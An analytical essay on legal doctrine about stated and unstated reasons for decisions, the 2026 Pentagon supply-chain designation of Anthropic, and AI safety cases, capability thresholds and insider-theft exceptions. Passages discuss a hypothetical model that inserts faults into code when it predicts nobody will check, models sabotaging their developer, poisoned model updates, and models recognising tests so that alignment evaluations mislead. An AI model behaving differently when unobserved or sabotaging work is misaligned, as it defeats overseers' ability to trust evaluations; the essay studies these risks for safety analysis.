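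Judges rarely treat statutes this way. Legislators vote on a text and often have different reasons for supporting it, so a judge would first have to decide whose reason counted. The legislature can also repeal a law it no longer wants, and a judge who did so would be taking over its job. A statute also remains in force when officials stop enforcing it. In 1953 the Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to enforce laws from the 1870s against racial discrimination in Washington restaurants, although officials had ignored those laws for decades.

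Laws that depend on an emergency are a narrow exception. Congress imposed rent control on Washington because of a housing shortage after the First World War, and then kept extending it. In *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924), the Supreme Court said that such a law could stop being valid once the emergency ended, and told a lower court to find out whether it had.

Ordinary regulation can rest on a reason that nobody ever stated. Courts uphold it if they can think of any legitimate purpose it might serve, and in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) the Supreme Court said it did not matter whether the legislature had that purpose in mind. Government lawyers could therefore defend the DeepSeek ban by citing backdoors or weak security, without showing that either concern motivated any member of Congress.

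### What agencies must explain

Courts check that an agency has acted for a purpose its statute allows by reading the explanation it gave at the time.

*SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943) concerned managers of a utility company who bought its shares while they were reorganizing it. The Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other investors because it thought earlier court rulings forbade this. The Supreme Court found that the rulings did not. The Commission's lawyers also offered a better argument, based on its long experience with reorganizations, but the Court would not consider it because the Commission had not relied on it at the time. Congress had given the decision to the Commission, and a court that upheld it for a different reason would in effect be making the decision itself.

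After this defeat, the Commission reconsidered the case, reached the same result by relying on its experience, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947.

The Court applied the rule to later reasons in *DHS v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In 2017 the acting secretary of homeland security, Elaine Duke, ended a program that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. She relied on the attorney general's opinion that the program was illegal. A judge found her explanation inadequate and gave the department 90 days to provide a better one. Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, then wrote a memo that added several policy reasons. Chief Justice John Roberts held that the department could either expand on Duke's reasoning or make a new decision based on new reasons. Nielsen had left Duke's decision in place, so the Court ignored the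 reasons she had added.

An agency can therefore replace its stated reason with another, but only by making a new decision, with whatever notice and consultation the law requires. This takes time and gives opponents a specific decision to challenge.

The stated reason also has to be genuine. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted to add a citizenship question to the census, saying the answers would help the Justice Department enforce the Voting Rights Act. But he had wanted the question since he took office, and his staff had looked for another department to request it. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* quotes the Court's finding of a "significant mismatch" between the decision and the reason he gave. Ross could lawfully have added the question, and the Court thought the evidence gave him reasonable grounds to,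 but he lost because he had not given his real reason.

The Court said that an agency may have unstated reasons as well as stated ones, and that judges should not reject a genuine stated reason merely because of the unstated ones. An unstated reason is therefore not enough to show pretext, and most challengers never get the kind of internal records that exposed Ross.

Courts are more trusting when the government cites national security. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court reviewed President Trump's restrictions on entry from several countries, most of them mainly Muslim. He had earlier called for a ban on Muslims entering the United States. The Court considered those remarks but upheld the restrictions because they were plausibly related to vetting travelers, which could justify them without any hostility to Islam.

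It is hard to know which of these two approaches applies when an agency cites security but its records suggest another motive. Just Security proposes asking what kind of decision the agency made. Judges should defer when military officials decide a tool is unsuitable for combat, because the officials know more about that than judges do. If officials use a security law to punish someone, judges should compare the stated reason with the record, as the Court did with Ross. Justice Clarence Thomas objected to this kind of review in the census case because an opponent can always accuse officials of bad faith. A judge who takes every accusation seriously will end up supervising a great many policies.

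### When only some of the reasons are good

Officials can also have a proper reason and an improper one for the same decision. When an Ohio school board declined to renew the contract of a teacher, Fred Doyle, it mentioned two incidents. He had told a radio station about a memo on how teachers should dress, and he had made obscene gestures at students. The Constitution protected his call to the radio station but not the gestures.

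In *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), the Supreme Court set out a same-decision test for such cases. Doyle, a teacher, first had to show that his protected speech was a substantial factor in the school board's decision to let him go. The board could still win by proving that it would have made the same decision without the speech. Otherwise, a teacher who expected to lose his job could protect himself by criticizing his employer.

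Under this test, the board wins only if it would have dismissed Doyle for the gestures even if he had never called the radio station. It isn't enough that the gestures really did bother the board, or that it *could* have dismissed him for them, since an employer can nearly always find some reason to dismiss someone.

European Union law has a similar rule for decisions that contain mistakes. In 2001 the European Commission blocked General Electric from buying Honeywell, another maker of aircraft equipment, on several grounds. Four years later an EU court found serious errors in the Commission's reasoning about how the merged company might use its range of products to shut out rivals. It upheld the ban anyway because the two companies also competed directly in some markets, including engines for large regional jets, and that was sufficient by itself. The EU's highest court applied the same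 principle to sanctions in 2013, when it said that one specific and well-supported reason could be enough to keep someone on a terrorism list if the other reasons failed. None of the reasons held up in that case, so the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi won.

The American test depends on what the school board would have done. The European court mainly asked whether the remaining ground was legally sufficient. That question is easier to answer from documents, but relying on it may leave standing a decision that the officials would never have made for that reason alone. American courts reviewing agencies fall between the two. They generally uphold a decision if one of several independent grounds is valid, unless it appears the agency would not have acted on that ground alone.

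All these rules help only with reasons that somebody stated. The Commission could fall back on direct competition because it had discussed that concern in 2001. Otherwise, EU law would generally have prevented the Commission from raising the concern for the first time in court.

### The ban on Claude

In 2026 two courts considered much the same explanation for excluding Claude from military systems, and came to opposite conclusions.

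On February 27, the day after Anthropic publicly refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was directing the Department of War to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

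The Department formally designated Anthropic under two laws in early March. According to the law firm Jones Walker, challenges to designations under the 2018 law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the other designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders, in a trial court in California.

| | 2011 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
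| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage a product or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation struck down, August 27 | Designation upheld 2 to 1, September 25 |

On March 26 the California judge, Rita Lin, issued a preliminary injunction blocking the government's measures in her case until she could decide it. According to Just Security, she found that the record strongly suggested the stated reasons were pretextual. She did not require the Department to use Claude. The Department needed a lawful reason to call Anthropic a security threat, but it could still switch to another supplier by ordinary means with hardly any reason.

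### The Department's reasons change

Lin gave her full decision in August, in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By then she had the government's records, and she found that a four-page memo contained its entire rationale. Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating Anthropic's contract, wrote it on March 2, three days after Hegseth had announced the outcome. Michael made several arguments:

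- **Contract terms.** By restricting lawful military uses, Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto."
- **Interference.** Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation.
- **Future versions.** Anthropic might introduce hidden vulnerabilities when it supplied a new model.
- **Hostility.** Anthropic had used the negotiations for publicity and become increasingly hostile in the press.

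The argument about interference did not hold up. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not dispute, that it cannot see the Department's prompts or alter a model once the Department has installed it. To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Department tests before use. Michael had repeated the warning in a court declaration on March 17, but a week later he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version and said that real-time access was not the Department's "true concern."

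Lin considered the government's shifting justifications evidence of pretext. The government had moved from an alleged veto over operations, backed by a power to switch Claude off, to a worry about how Anthropic might train the next model. Michael had already mentioned that worry in March, so *Chenery* did not prevent the government from relying on it. The change is suspicious mainly because the worry about training had been a secondary point, and nobody had shown that the Department would have designated Anthropic for that reason alone.

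The concern about future models was also a poor reason to single out Anthropic. Any AI supplier could hide something in an update, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models whose inner workings nobody fully understands. The remaining reason was distrust of Anthropic, much of which Michael had based on the company's public statements.

Lin also compared the government's fears with its behavior. On February 24, Hegseth had threatened to use a different law to force Anthropic to supply Claude, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. He presumably would not have wanted a contract with a company he believed might sabotage military software.

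### Did Anthropic's speech cause the ban?

To show retaliation, Anthropic had to prove that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's action. The government could then try to prove that it would have acted anyway. Lin took this test from *Hartman v. Moore* (2006), which follows *Mt. Healthy*. The government argued that the Department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had quietly refused its terms.

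Lin was not convinced. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, during which the Department had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance and its July 2025 contract. Nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. She added that if the Department feared secret changes to Claude whatever the contract said, as the government now argued, Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by signing.

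That last inference seems weak. In Lin's own account of the February 24 meeting, Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic if it did not accept his terms by February 27, which strongly suggests that accepting them would have prevented the designation. Her better evidence comes from the documents that imposed the ban, in which Hegseth and Michael both complained about Anthropic's rhetoric.

A month later, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao of the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term it considered essential.

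The two courts disagreed partly because they were reviewing different things. Anthropic's refusal to accept the Department's terms could explain why the Department would remove Claude from its own supply chain. It is a much worse explanation for making the federal housing finance agency stop using Claude, or for forbidding a military contractor to do unrelated business with Anthropic. The government admitted in Lin's court that no statute authorized Hegseth's order to contractors. The D.C. Circuit had to rule only on the supply-chain exclusion.

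### How far the 2018 law reaches

The majority did not think the Department needed to show that Anthropic meant harm. It held that, under the 2018 law, a supply-chain risk exists if any person may manipulate a product in a way that denies its function to the government. Katsas wrote that this depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic replied that it had no remote switch, but the majority pointed out that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Department could not be expected to keep using an old version forever.

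On this interpretation, it hardly mattered that Michael's argument about interference failed, because the remaining concern about future training was enough by itself to sustain the designation. The ban on the General Electric merger had survived in much the same way.

The judges also deferred heavily to the Department. When the same panel declined in April to suspend the designation, it weighed possible financial harm to one company against interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Rao called AI "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is equally true of the models the Department bought instead.

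Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage," she concluded that Congress was concerned with deliberate and deceptive acts. Anthropic had openly told the Department which uses it would not allow. If that counts as manipulation, she warned, the company that replaces Anthropic will have to accept whatever the secretary demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026) similarly argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words suggest it had other threats in mind.

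The government's supporters think Lin misjudged the risk. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, agrees in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that citing national security should not end a court's review. But he says Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it does not show that Anthropic might secretly tamper with its product, which is the risk the 2011 law addresses.

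The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about that narrower law, so both rulings can stand. On October 13 Anthropic asked all the court's active judges to rehear its case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) describes the petition. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive. It also complains that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The panel had considered any such error harmless because the Department heard Anthropic's objections afterwards and rejected them.

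The court had not announced a decision by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

### Companies and other private bodies

None of these rules applies to a company that withholds its own model. The company isn't using power that Congress gave it, so no court will ask whether it acted for the right reason or gave that reason in time.

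There are exceptions, mostly in employment law. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), a newspaper company had dismissed a 62-year-old employee, who sued for age discrimination. The company then learned that she had copied confidential documents, and said it would have fired her for that alone. The Supreme Court held that this could not excuse the original dismissal, because the company had not known about the copying at the time. But the new reason did count from the day the company discovered it, so the company would not normally have to take her back, and her claim to lost pay would normally stop on that day.

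Most restrictions on AI raise no such legal claim, so the question is what a company ought to do. Suppose a company says it is withholding a model until it has a classifier that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks. Its staff have also found, but not disclosed, that the model sometimes inserts faults into code when it seems to predict that nobody will check. Once the classifier works, should the company release the model?

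**The danger is still real.** The company's failure to mention the faulty code in its announcement would not protect a hospital that relied on that code. The *Chenery* rule offers little help to customers who want the model, because it exists partly to keep courts from making decisions that Congress gave to an agency, and here nobody has a better claim than the company to decide whether to release its model. It would be strange to penalize the company for poor communication by exposing the public to a known fault.

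**Outsiders could not contest the reason.** The company's staff may have misread their results. The faults may have come from a bug in the test, or a rival's model already on sale may behave the same way. Outsiders cannot point this out if they do not know about the finding. In his memo, for example, Michael told Hegseth that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic could have corrected him quickly, but it did not see the memo until after it had sued.

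Keeping a restriction for an unstated reason is also unfair to people who acted on the stated one. Outside researchers may have spent months helping to test the classifier because they thought it was the only obstacle to lifting the restriction. If a company can always fall back on a reason it never mentioned, it has little incentive to give its reasons, and it can keep its restrictions indefinitely.

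The danger is a strong reason not to release the model today, but no one has had a chance to contest it, which is a strong reason not to withhold the model indefinitely on the company's word. A short extension of the restriction can address both concerns.

Courts sometimes leave an agency's restriction in place while the agency corrects its errors. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had labeled Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, a military company without first giving it a fair chance to respond. According to the Northern District of California order, the D.C. Circuit left the label in place while the Pentagon corrected its procedure, because it had found only procedural errors. Judge Lin struck down Anthropic's designation immediately because the errors in that case were substantive and the government had shown no harm from five months without the designation.

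A company could announce that the classifier works and that the risk of cyberattacks is no longer its reason for restricting the model. It would then describe another problem it has found and keep the restriction for a fixed period, such as 60 days. Meanwhile, it would publish its evidence and let outside researchers try to reproduce the problem. If it had not made its case by the deadline, it would release the model.

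The company should have to show that the new reason is sufficient by itself. A good test is what it did when it first learned of the faults. If executives saw the results and still planned to release the model once the classifier was ready, they evidently did not think the faults were enough to withhold it. If they have since changed their minds, they should explain why. The Department's two years of satisfaction with Anthropic counted against the Department for much the same reason.

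Some evidence is too dangerous to publish, such as a new way to make a pathogen. But a company that finds one can keep the method secret and still give the reason for its restriction. It could say that the concern is biological and show the details to a government laboratory or an independent evaluator. Similarly, before the US government labels an organization a security threat, it usually has to give the organization the unclassified evidence and let it reply.

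If the unstated reason is commercial, the company doesn't need an extension. It may keep a model to itself to gain an advantage over its rivals, and it can say so. It should not call the restriction a safety measure after the safety problem has gone, because customers and regulators may make allowances for safety that they wouldn't make for profit.

The same approach could work for volunteer projects. If QEMU's copyright concern lapsed, a maintainer with another objection could explain it to the other contributors and ask to keep the ban on AI-written code until the next release. That would give the maintainer a fair hearing without letting one person's unspoken dislike become project policy.

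The weakness of an extension is that a company can grant itself another. No court will stop it, and 60 days can become a year. The Atlantic Council has proposed that emergency government orders expire after 30 days unless there is new evidence, which suggests a reasonable limit. A company could promise in advance to extend a restriction a second time only if it has learned something new, and to let an outside evaluator decide whether it has.

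The company's release plan also affects how much benefit of the doubt it deserves during the extension. Weights can't be taken back once they are published, so if the company plans to publish them, even fairly weak evidence of a serious fault justifies waiting. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can withdraw access within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. A company with only a vague worry about a model it hosts could therefore release it to some customers, watch for faults, and restore the restriction if it finds any.

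## What happens to a safety case when its main argument stops holding?

A safety case states a company's reason for releasing a model, and that reason can lapse just as a reason for withholding one can. The company can then restrict the model, find another argument for releasing it, or change what it was trying to prove. Anthropic has done all three since 2025.

### How a safety case is built

A safety case starts with one broad claim and breaks it into smaller claims that people can check. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a template for arguing that releasing a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template divides this into the claim that the model would not make conventional attackers more dangerous, even without safeguards, and the claim that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

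The evidence for the claim about conventional attackers might be that the model failed a set of hacking exercises. That result means little without an argument that a model which fails the exercises could not help a real attacker. Feakins and colleagues criticize the template for omitting this argument for new kinds of attack and attaching the evidence directly to the claim. This is a serious gap, because a model's performance on familiar exercises is weak evidence of whether it could help with attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

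A defeater is a reason such a case might be wrong. For example, the testers may have given the model too little time, or real hackers may have better tools. The developer can answer a defeater with new evidence, change the system so that the doubt no longer applies, or leave it on record as a risk that someone must accept. Barrett and colleagues want outsiders to have the explicit job of finding defeaters, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. They decide which doubt to investigate first by considering how likely it is to prove correct, how much it would damage the case, and how much work it would take to resolve.

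### Why inability arguments expire

The cyber template is an inability argument, meaning that it defends the model as safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe how to make one:

1. A *red team*, a group of testers who play the attackers, lists ways in which people could use the model to cause the harm, or in which the model could cause it by itself.
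2. The team designs *proxy tasks*, which a model would have to be able to do in order to carry out those plans.
3. The developers train the model on the tasks, so that any failure reflects a lack of ability and not a lack of practice.
4. If the model still fails, the developers argue that it will go on failing for as long as they offer it, and that the red team was about as inventive as real attackers.

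An inability argument is attractive because it does not depend on safeguards. If a model cannot help anyone build a weapon, it is harmless in that respect even if someone steals it. But the argument applies only to one model at one time. The next model may pass the tasks this one failed, and so may the same model if somebody writes better *scaffolding*, software that helps a model plan and use tools. Developers also weaken the argument as they make their models more capable.

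Clymer and colleagues expected this. They predicted that developers would rely first on inability, then on control (safeguards that stop a capable model from causing harm), and then on trustworthiness (evidence that the model would not cause harm even if it could). Eventually, people might have to defer to AI advisers that had proved credible.

A developer cannot switch from one of these arguments to another just by editing a document. Test results showing that a model is bad at biology do not help show that a classifier will block biology questions. The developer needs new evidence, and may not have it when the old argument fails. This is roughly why Anthropic paused the release of new frontier models in November 2026.

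### Claude Opus 4 and the thresholds after it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model would need stronger protections. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To keep using its ordinary protections for a model, Anthropic had to show that the model was far enough below the threshold. If it could not, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

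Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under this rule on May 22, 2025. It had ruled out that earlier models crossed the weapons threshold, but it could no longer do so for this one, though it did not say that the model had crossed it. It therefore applied stronger protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which included classifiers to block weapons-related requests and tighter security against theft of the model's weights. People could still use the model for nearly everything else.

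When Anthropic's inability argument failed, the company imposed a fairly narrow restriction and gave doubt about the model's abilities as its reason. Such doubt can be hard to remove. Better tests might have cleared Opus 4, but they would have done little to clear its more capable successors. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. That does not show that Opus 4 could have done so 16 months earlier, but the precaution would soon have become necessary anyway.

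Anthropic has revised its thresholds several times since then. The table gives Anthropic's judgments on three of the current ones, as defined in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Threshold | What AI could do | Anthropic's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with a basic technical background | Mythos 5.1 has reached it (September 2026) |
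| New chemical or biological weapons | Replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Mythos 5.1 has not reached it, "with some uncertainty" (September 2026) |
| Automated AI research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Met, because of expected progress (November 2026) |

Anthropic still uses an inability argument for new weapons, but the argument is getting weaker. In June, Anthropic called its conclusion about Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models, and thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. An outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, found that most of the argument for the next model depended on exercises with human testers, where the model fell short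 on strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. A developer could train a later model to overcome these weaknesses.

Anthropic added biological safeguards to Fable 5 before this argument had completely failed. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes making this kind of early action a rule. Companies would keep the existing thresholds and add warning levels below them, based on which obstacles a model removes for someone trying to make a weapon. A company would then have some time to prepare its next argument while the current one still held.

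Anthropic has had more trouble with its threshold for automated research, which in February 2026 was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. So Anthropic also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, which gave the safety case some support if the argument that the model lacked this ability failed.

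Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The policy no longer includes the entry-level test, and the threshold now depends partly on whether automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic defines a doubling as two years' normal progress in one. For example, if more computing power and better algorithms would normally produce a ninefold improvement in a year, doubling the pace would produce an 81-fold improvement in that time.

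*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a November 10 securities filing that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and did not think its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had reached the threshold by itself. METR, an independent evaluator, had already reviewed the evidence up to July. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not yet been crossed. A small measurement error could defeat an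 inability argument this close to the threshold.

### The exception for insiders

Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet. The standard already didn't cover theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. After the change, it also didn't cover theft by any insider compromised by a state, or by any "sophisticated insider", which roughly meant any employee with access to the systems that process a model's weights.

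Anthropic's explanation, in the policy's changelog, worked backwards from the two threats that the standard was meant to address:

- **Weapons.** The danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. A jailbreak that worked for everyone was more likely to cause this than a theft, and relatively few employees were capable of stealing the model.
- **Automated research.** The danger was mostly that AI systems would sabotage the company from inside, which does not require anyone to steal them.

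This is a reasonable way to test a safeguard. The two harms are reasons to require protection against insiders only if that protection makes them less likely.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, objected the day after the release. He thought the exception might cover a large share of Anthropic's technical staff. Criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account, so defenses that cannot stop employees may not stop criminals either. He also disputed Anthropic's account of the threats, arguing that someone might steal the model for another purpose and let it spread, and that a careless developer who stole a model that could automate research could use it to speed up its own work.

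Greenblatt's best point was that the ASL-3 standard had to last until the next threshold, so it would also apply to models far more capable than Opus 4. Even if Anthropic was right that insiders hardly mattered for Opus 4, it could be wrong about a model it built a year later. Greenblatt conceded that the danger from Opus 4 itself was limited and that most other companies had worse policies.

Greenblatt also suspected from the timing that Anthropic had found it could not meet the old standard. One reader replied that a company learns more about a risk as it gets closer, so it may have good reason to lower a requirement late. Greenblatt answered that outsiders need time to comment before a change takes effect. The reader is right that a late change can be correct, but a company that makes one should expect suspicion and explain why it could not have acted sooner. Anthropic called the change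 "a minor revision" and did not explain the timing, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have dropped the requirement if meeting it had been easy.

Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, earlier versions of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that pausing while less careful developers continued might make the world less safe. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

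Anthropic partly answers Greenblatt in its current policy. It says it will try not to lower its published safety goals simply because it cannot achieve them. It also raises its concern about insiders again at the threshold for automated research, where it recommends that developers show that even malicious employees with the most access, up to the chief executive, could not use a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to keep records of all critical AI development work and search them for suspicious behavior by people and AI systems.

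Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" its recommendations for the industry unilaterally. In 2025, its policy required security strong enough to stop theft by states before it could train or deploy a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress. By the time it announced in November 2026 that it had met the research threshold, it only recommended comparable security.

### When a rival releases a comparable model

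A developer may also want to relax its safeguards because a competitor has released a similar model without them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements in that situation. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

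Anthropic's commitment to delay a dangerous model depends on what its competitors are doing. It promises to delay if three things are true: it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated research; it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one; and it lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong protections, Anthropic promises to match them, and to delay until it can.

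That leaves out the case in which a careless competitor is close behind, which is probably when Anthropic would be under the most pressure to continue. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other circumstances, but does not promise one. If it goes ahead partly because others pose similar risks, it must publish a comparison of its models and protections with theirs. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve. Anthropic also promises to admit when it thinks its models pose a significant risk, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models.

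A developer that uses such an argument no longer has to show in its safety case that its model is safe, only that the model adds little to an existing danger. Anthropic calls this added danger *marginal risk*. The narrower claim is sometimes sensible, such as when anyone can already download a model that gives the same dangerous instructions.

The argument is less reassuring when several companies use it. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, and one removes a safeguard because the other's is weak. The second company can then cite that removal to justify weakening its own safeguard further. Each step may add little risk, but the total could become large. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective and Anthropic's requirement to disclose the overall risk both make this somewhat harder.

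A competitor's release also has no bearing on some risks, such as the risk that a model will sabotage the company that built it.

### Does a second argument help?

How much a safety case weakens when one argument fails depends on how its arguments fit together. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) distinguishes two arrangements. *Alternative* arguments each support the claim alone. For example, an engineer might argue that software is fit for use both because it passed its tests and because a mathematical check found no errors. *Complementary* arguments each cover part of the claim, so the case needs all of them. An argument that a machine is safe because its makers have dealt with fire, electric shock and moving parts would fail if they had dealt with only two.

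Alternative arguments resemble independently sufficient reasons for a restriction, and complementary arguments resemble jointly sufficient ones. Guiochet and colleagues give a formula for the confidence $g(A)$ that two alternative arguments, $B$ and $C$, provide in a claim $A$:

$$g(A) = p\,g(B) + q\,g(C) - p\,q\,g(B)\,g(C)$$

Here $g(B)$ and $g(C)$ are the confidence in each argument, from 0 to 1, and $p$ and $q$ are how strongly each argument would support the claim if that argument were certain. When $p$ and $q$ are both 1, confidence of 0.5 in one argument and 0.75 in the other gives confidence of 0.875 in the claim. If the claim needed both arguments in full, the same figures would give only $0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.375$.

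Most safety cases contain many complementary parts, and small doubts about them add up. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of the cyber case with seven components, all of them necessary. To be 95 percent confident in the overall claim, they needed to be 99.3 percent confident in each component, since $0.993^7 \approx 0.95$. With only 95 percent confidence in each, their overall confidence would have been about 70 percent. They doubted that developers could often be 99.3 percent confident, particularly about future events, and suggested that supporting a single claim with several different arguments might help.

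Robin Bloomfield and Bev Littlewood, who study software reliability, examined safety arguments with several legs in a 2003 paper. Engineers sometimes install two different safety systems in case one fails, and a second leg can back up an argument in the same way. But two legs that seem separate may depend on the same assumption.

Suppose that each of two legs has a 0.1 chance of failing. If they are independent, the chance that both fail is $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$. Now suppose that they share an assumption that has a 0.05 chance of being false, in which case both fail, and that they are otherwise independent. Each leg still has a 0.1 chance of failing overall, so its chance of failing when the assumption is true, $r$, must satisfy

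$$0.05 + 0.95r = 0.1, \qquad r \approx 0.0526$$

The chance that both legs fail is then

$$0.05 + 0.95r^2 \approx 0.053$$

This is more than five times as high as it would be with independent legs. Adding a third leg that rests on the same assumption would lower the figure only to about 0.050, so the developer would do better to investigate the assumption.

AI developers face a version of this problem. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic claims that its models are very unlikely to have a severe form of misalignment that affects their behavior everywhere and that nobody has noticed. It offers four supporting arguments:

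- experience with earlier Claude models;
- experiments with training processes that researchers deliberately designed to cause problems;
- the particular way in which Anthropic trained these models;
- its assessment of the models' alignment.

According to the report, the experiments and the training process each make such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them with the other arguments. But Anthropic also acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. If they do, its alignment assessment could be misleading, and so could its experience with earlier models, to the extent that it judged them by similar tests. The argument about the training process probably depends less on how a model behaves in tests, which makes it more valuable as independent support than "somewhat unlikely" suggests.

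The report also claims that Anthropic has considered the right threats. The whole case depends on this claim, so no number of arguments about misalignment can make up for its failure.

### Keeping a safety case up to date

A developer can respond to a failed argument only if somebody notices the failure. Carmen Carlan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers link the claims in a safety case to measurements and use software to help revise the case when the measurements change. They adapted the method from self-driving cars and demonstrated it on a safety case about hacking ability. If a new model passed an exercise that the developer had claimed it would fail, the software could flag the affected claims for people to review.

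Clymer and colleagues also recommend that outside auditors keep checking whether a safety case still holds and immediately revoke a model's certification if new evidence invalidates it. The two proposals would work well together, though both are better at catching failures that somebody thought to measure. A new jailbreak might not affect any existing measurement until people had already used it.

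Developers would also need to estimate how much a new doubt reduces their confidence. Barrett and colleagues tried this with language models instead of human experts, using a variation of the Delphi method, in which panelists make estimates and then revise them after seeing one another's reasoning. Other people can rerun such a panel and read its reasoning more easily than they could with human experts. But language models may share the same blind spots, so their agreement might be weak evidence, just as two argument legs can fail together if they share a weakness.

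Feakins and colleagues have a broader criticism of the safety cases that AI alignment researchers write. They say the researchers mostly argue that a model is safe to release because its developers tested it and found no problem. Aircraft engineers run tests too, but they also rely on decisions they made throughout the design to reduce the chance of harm. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to do the same, for instance by changing a model's training to limit what it learns about weapons.

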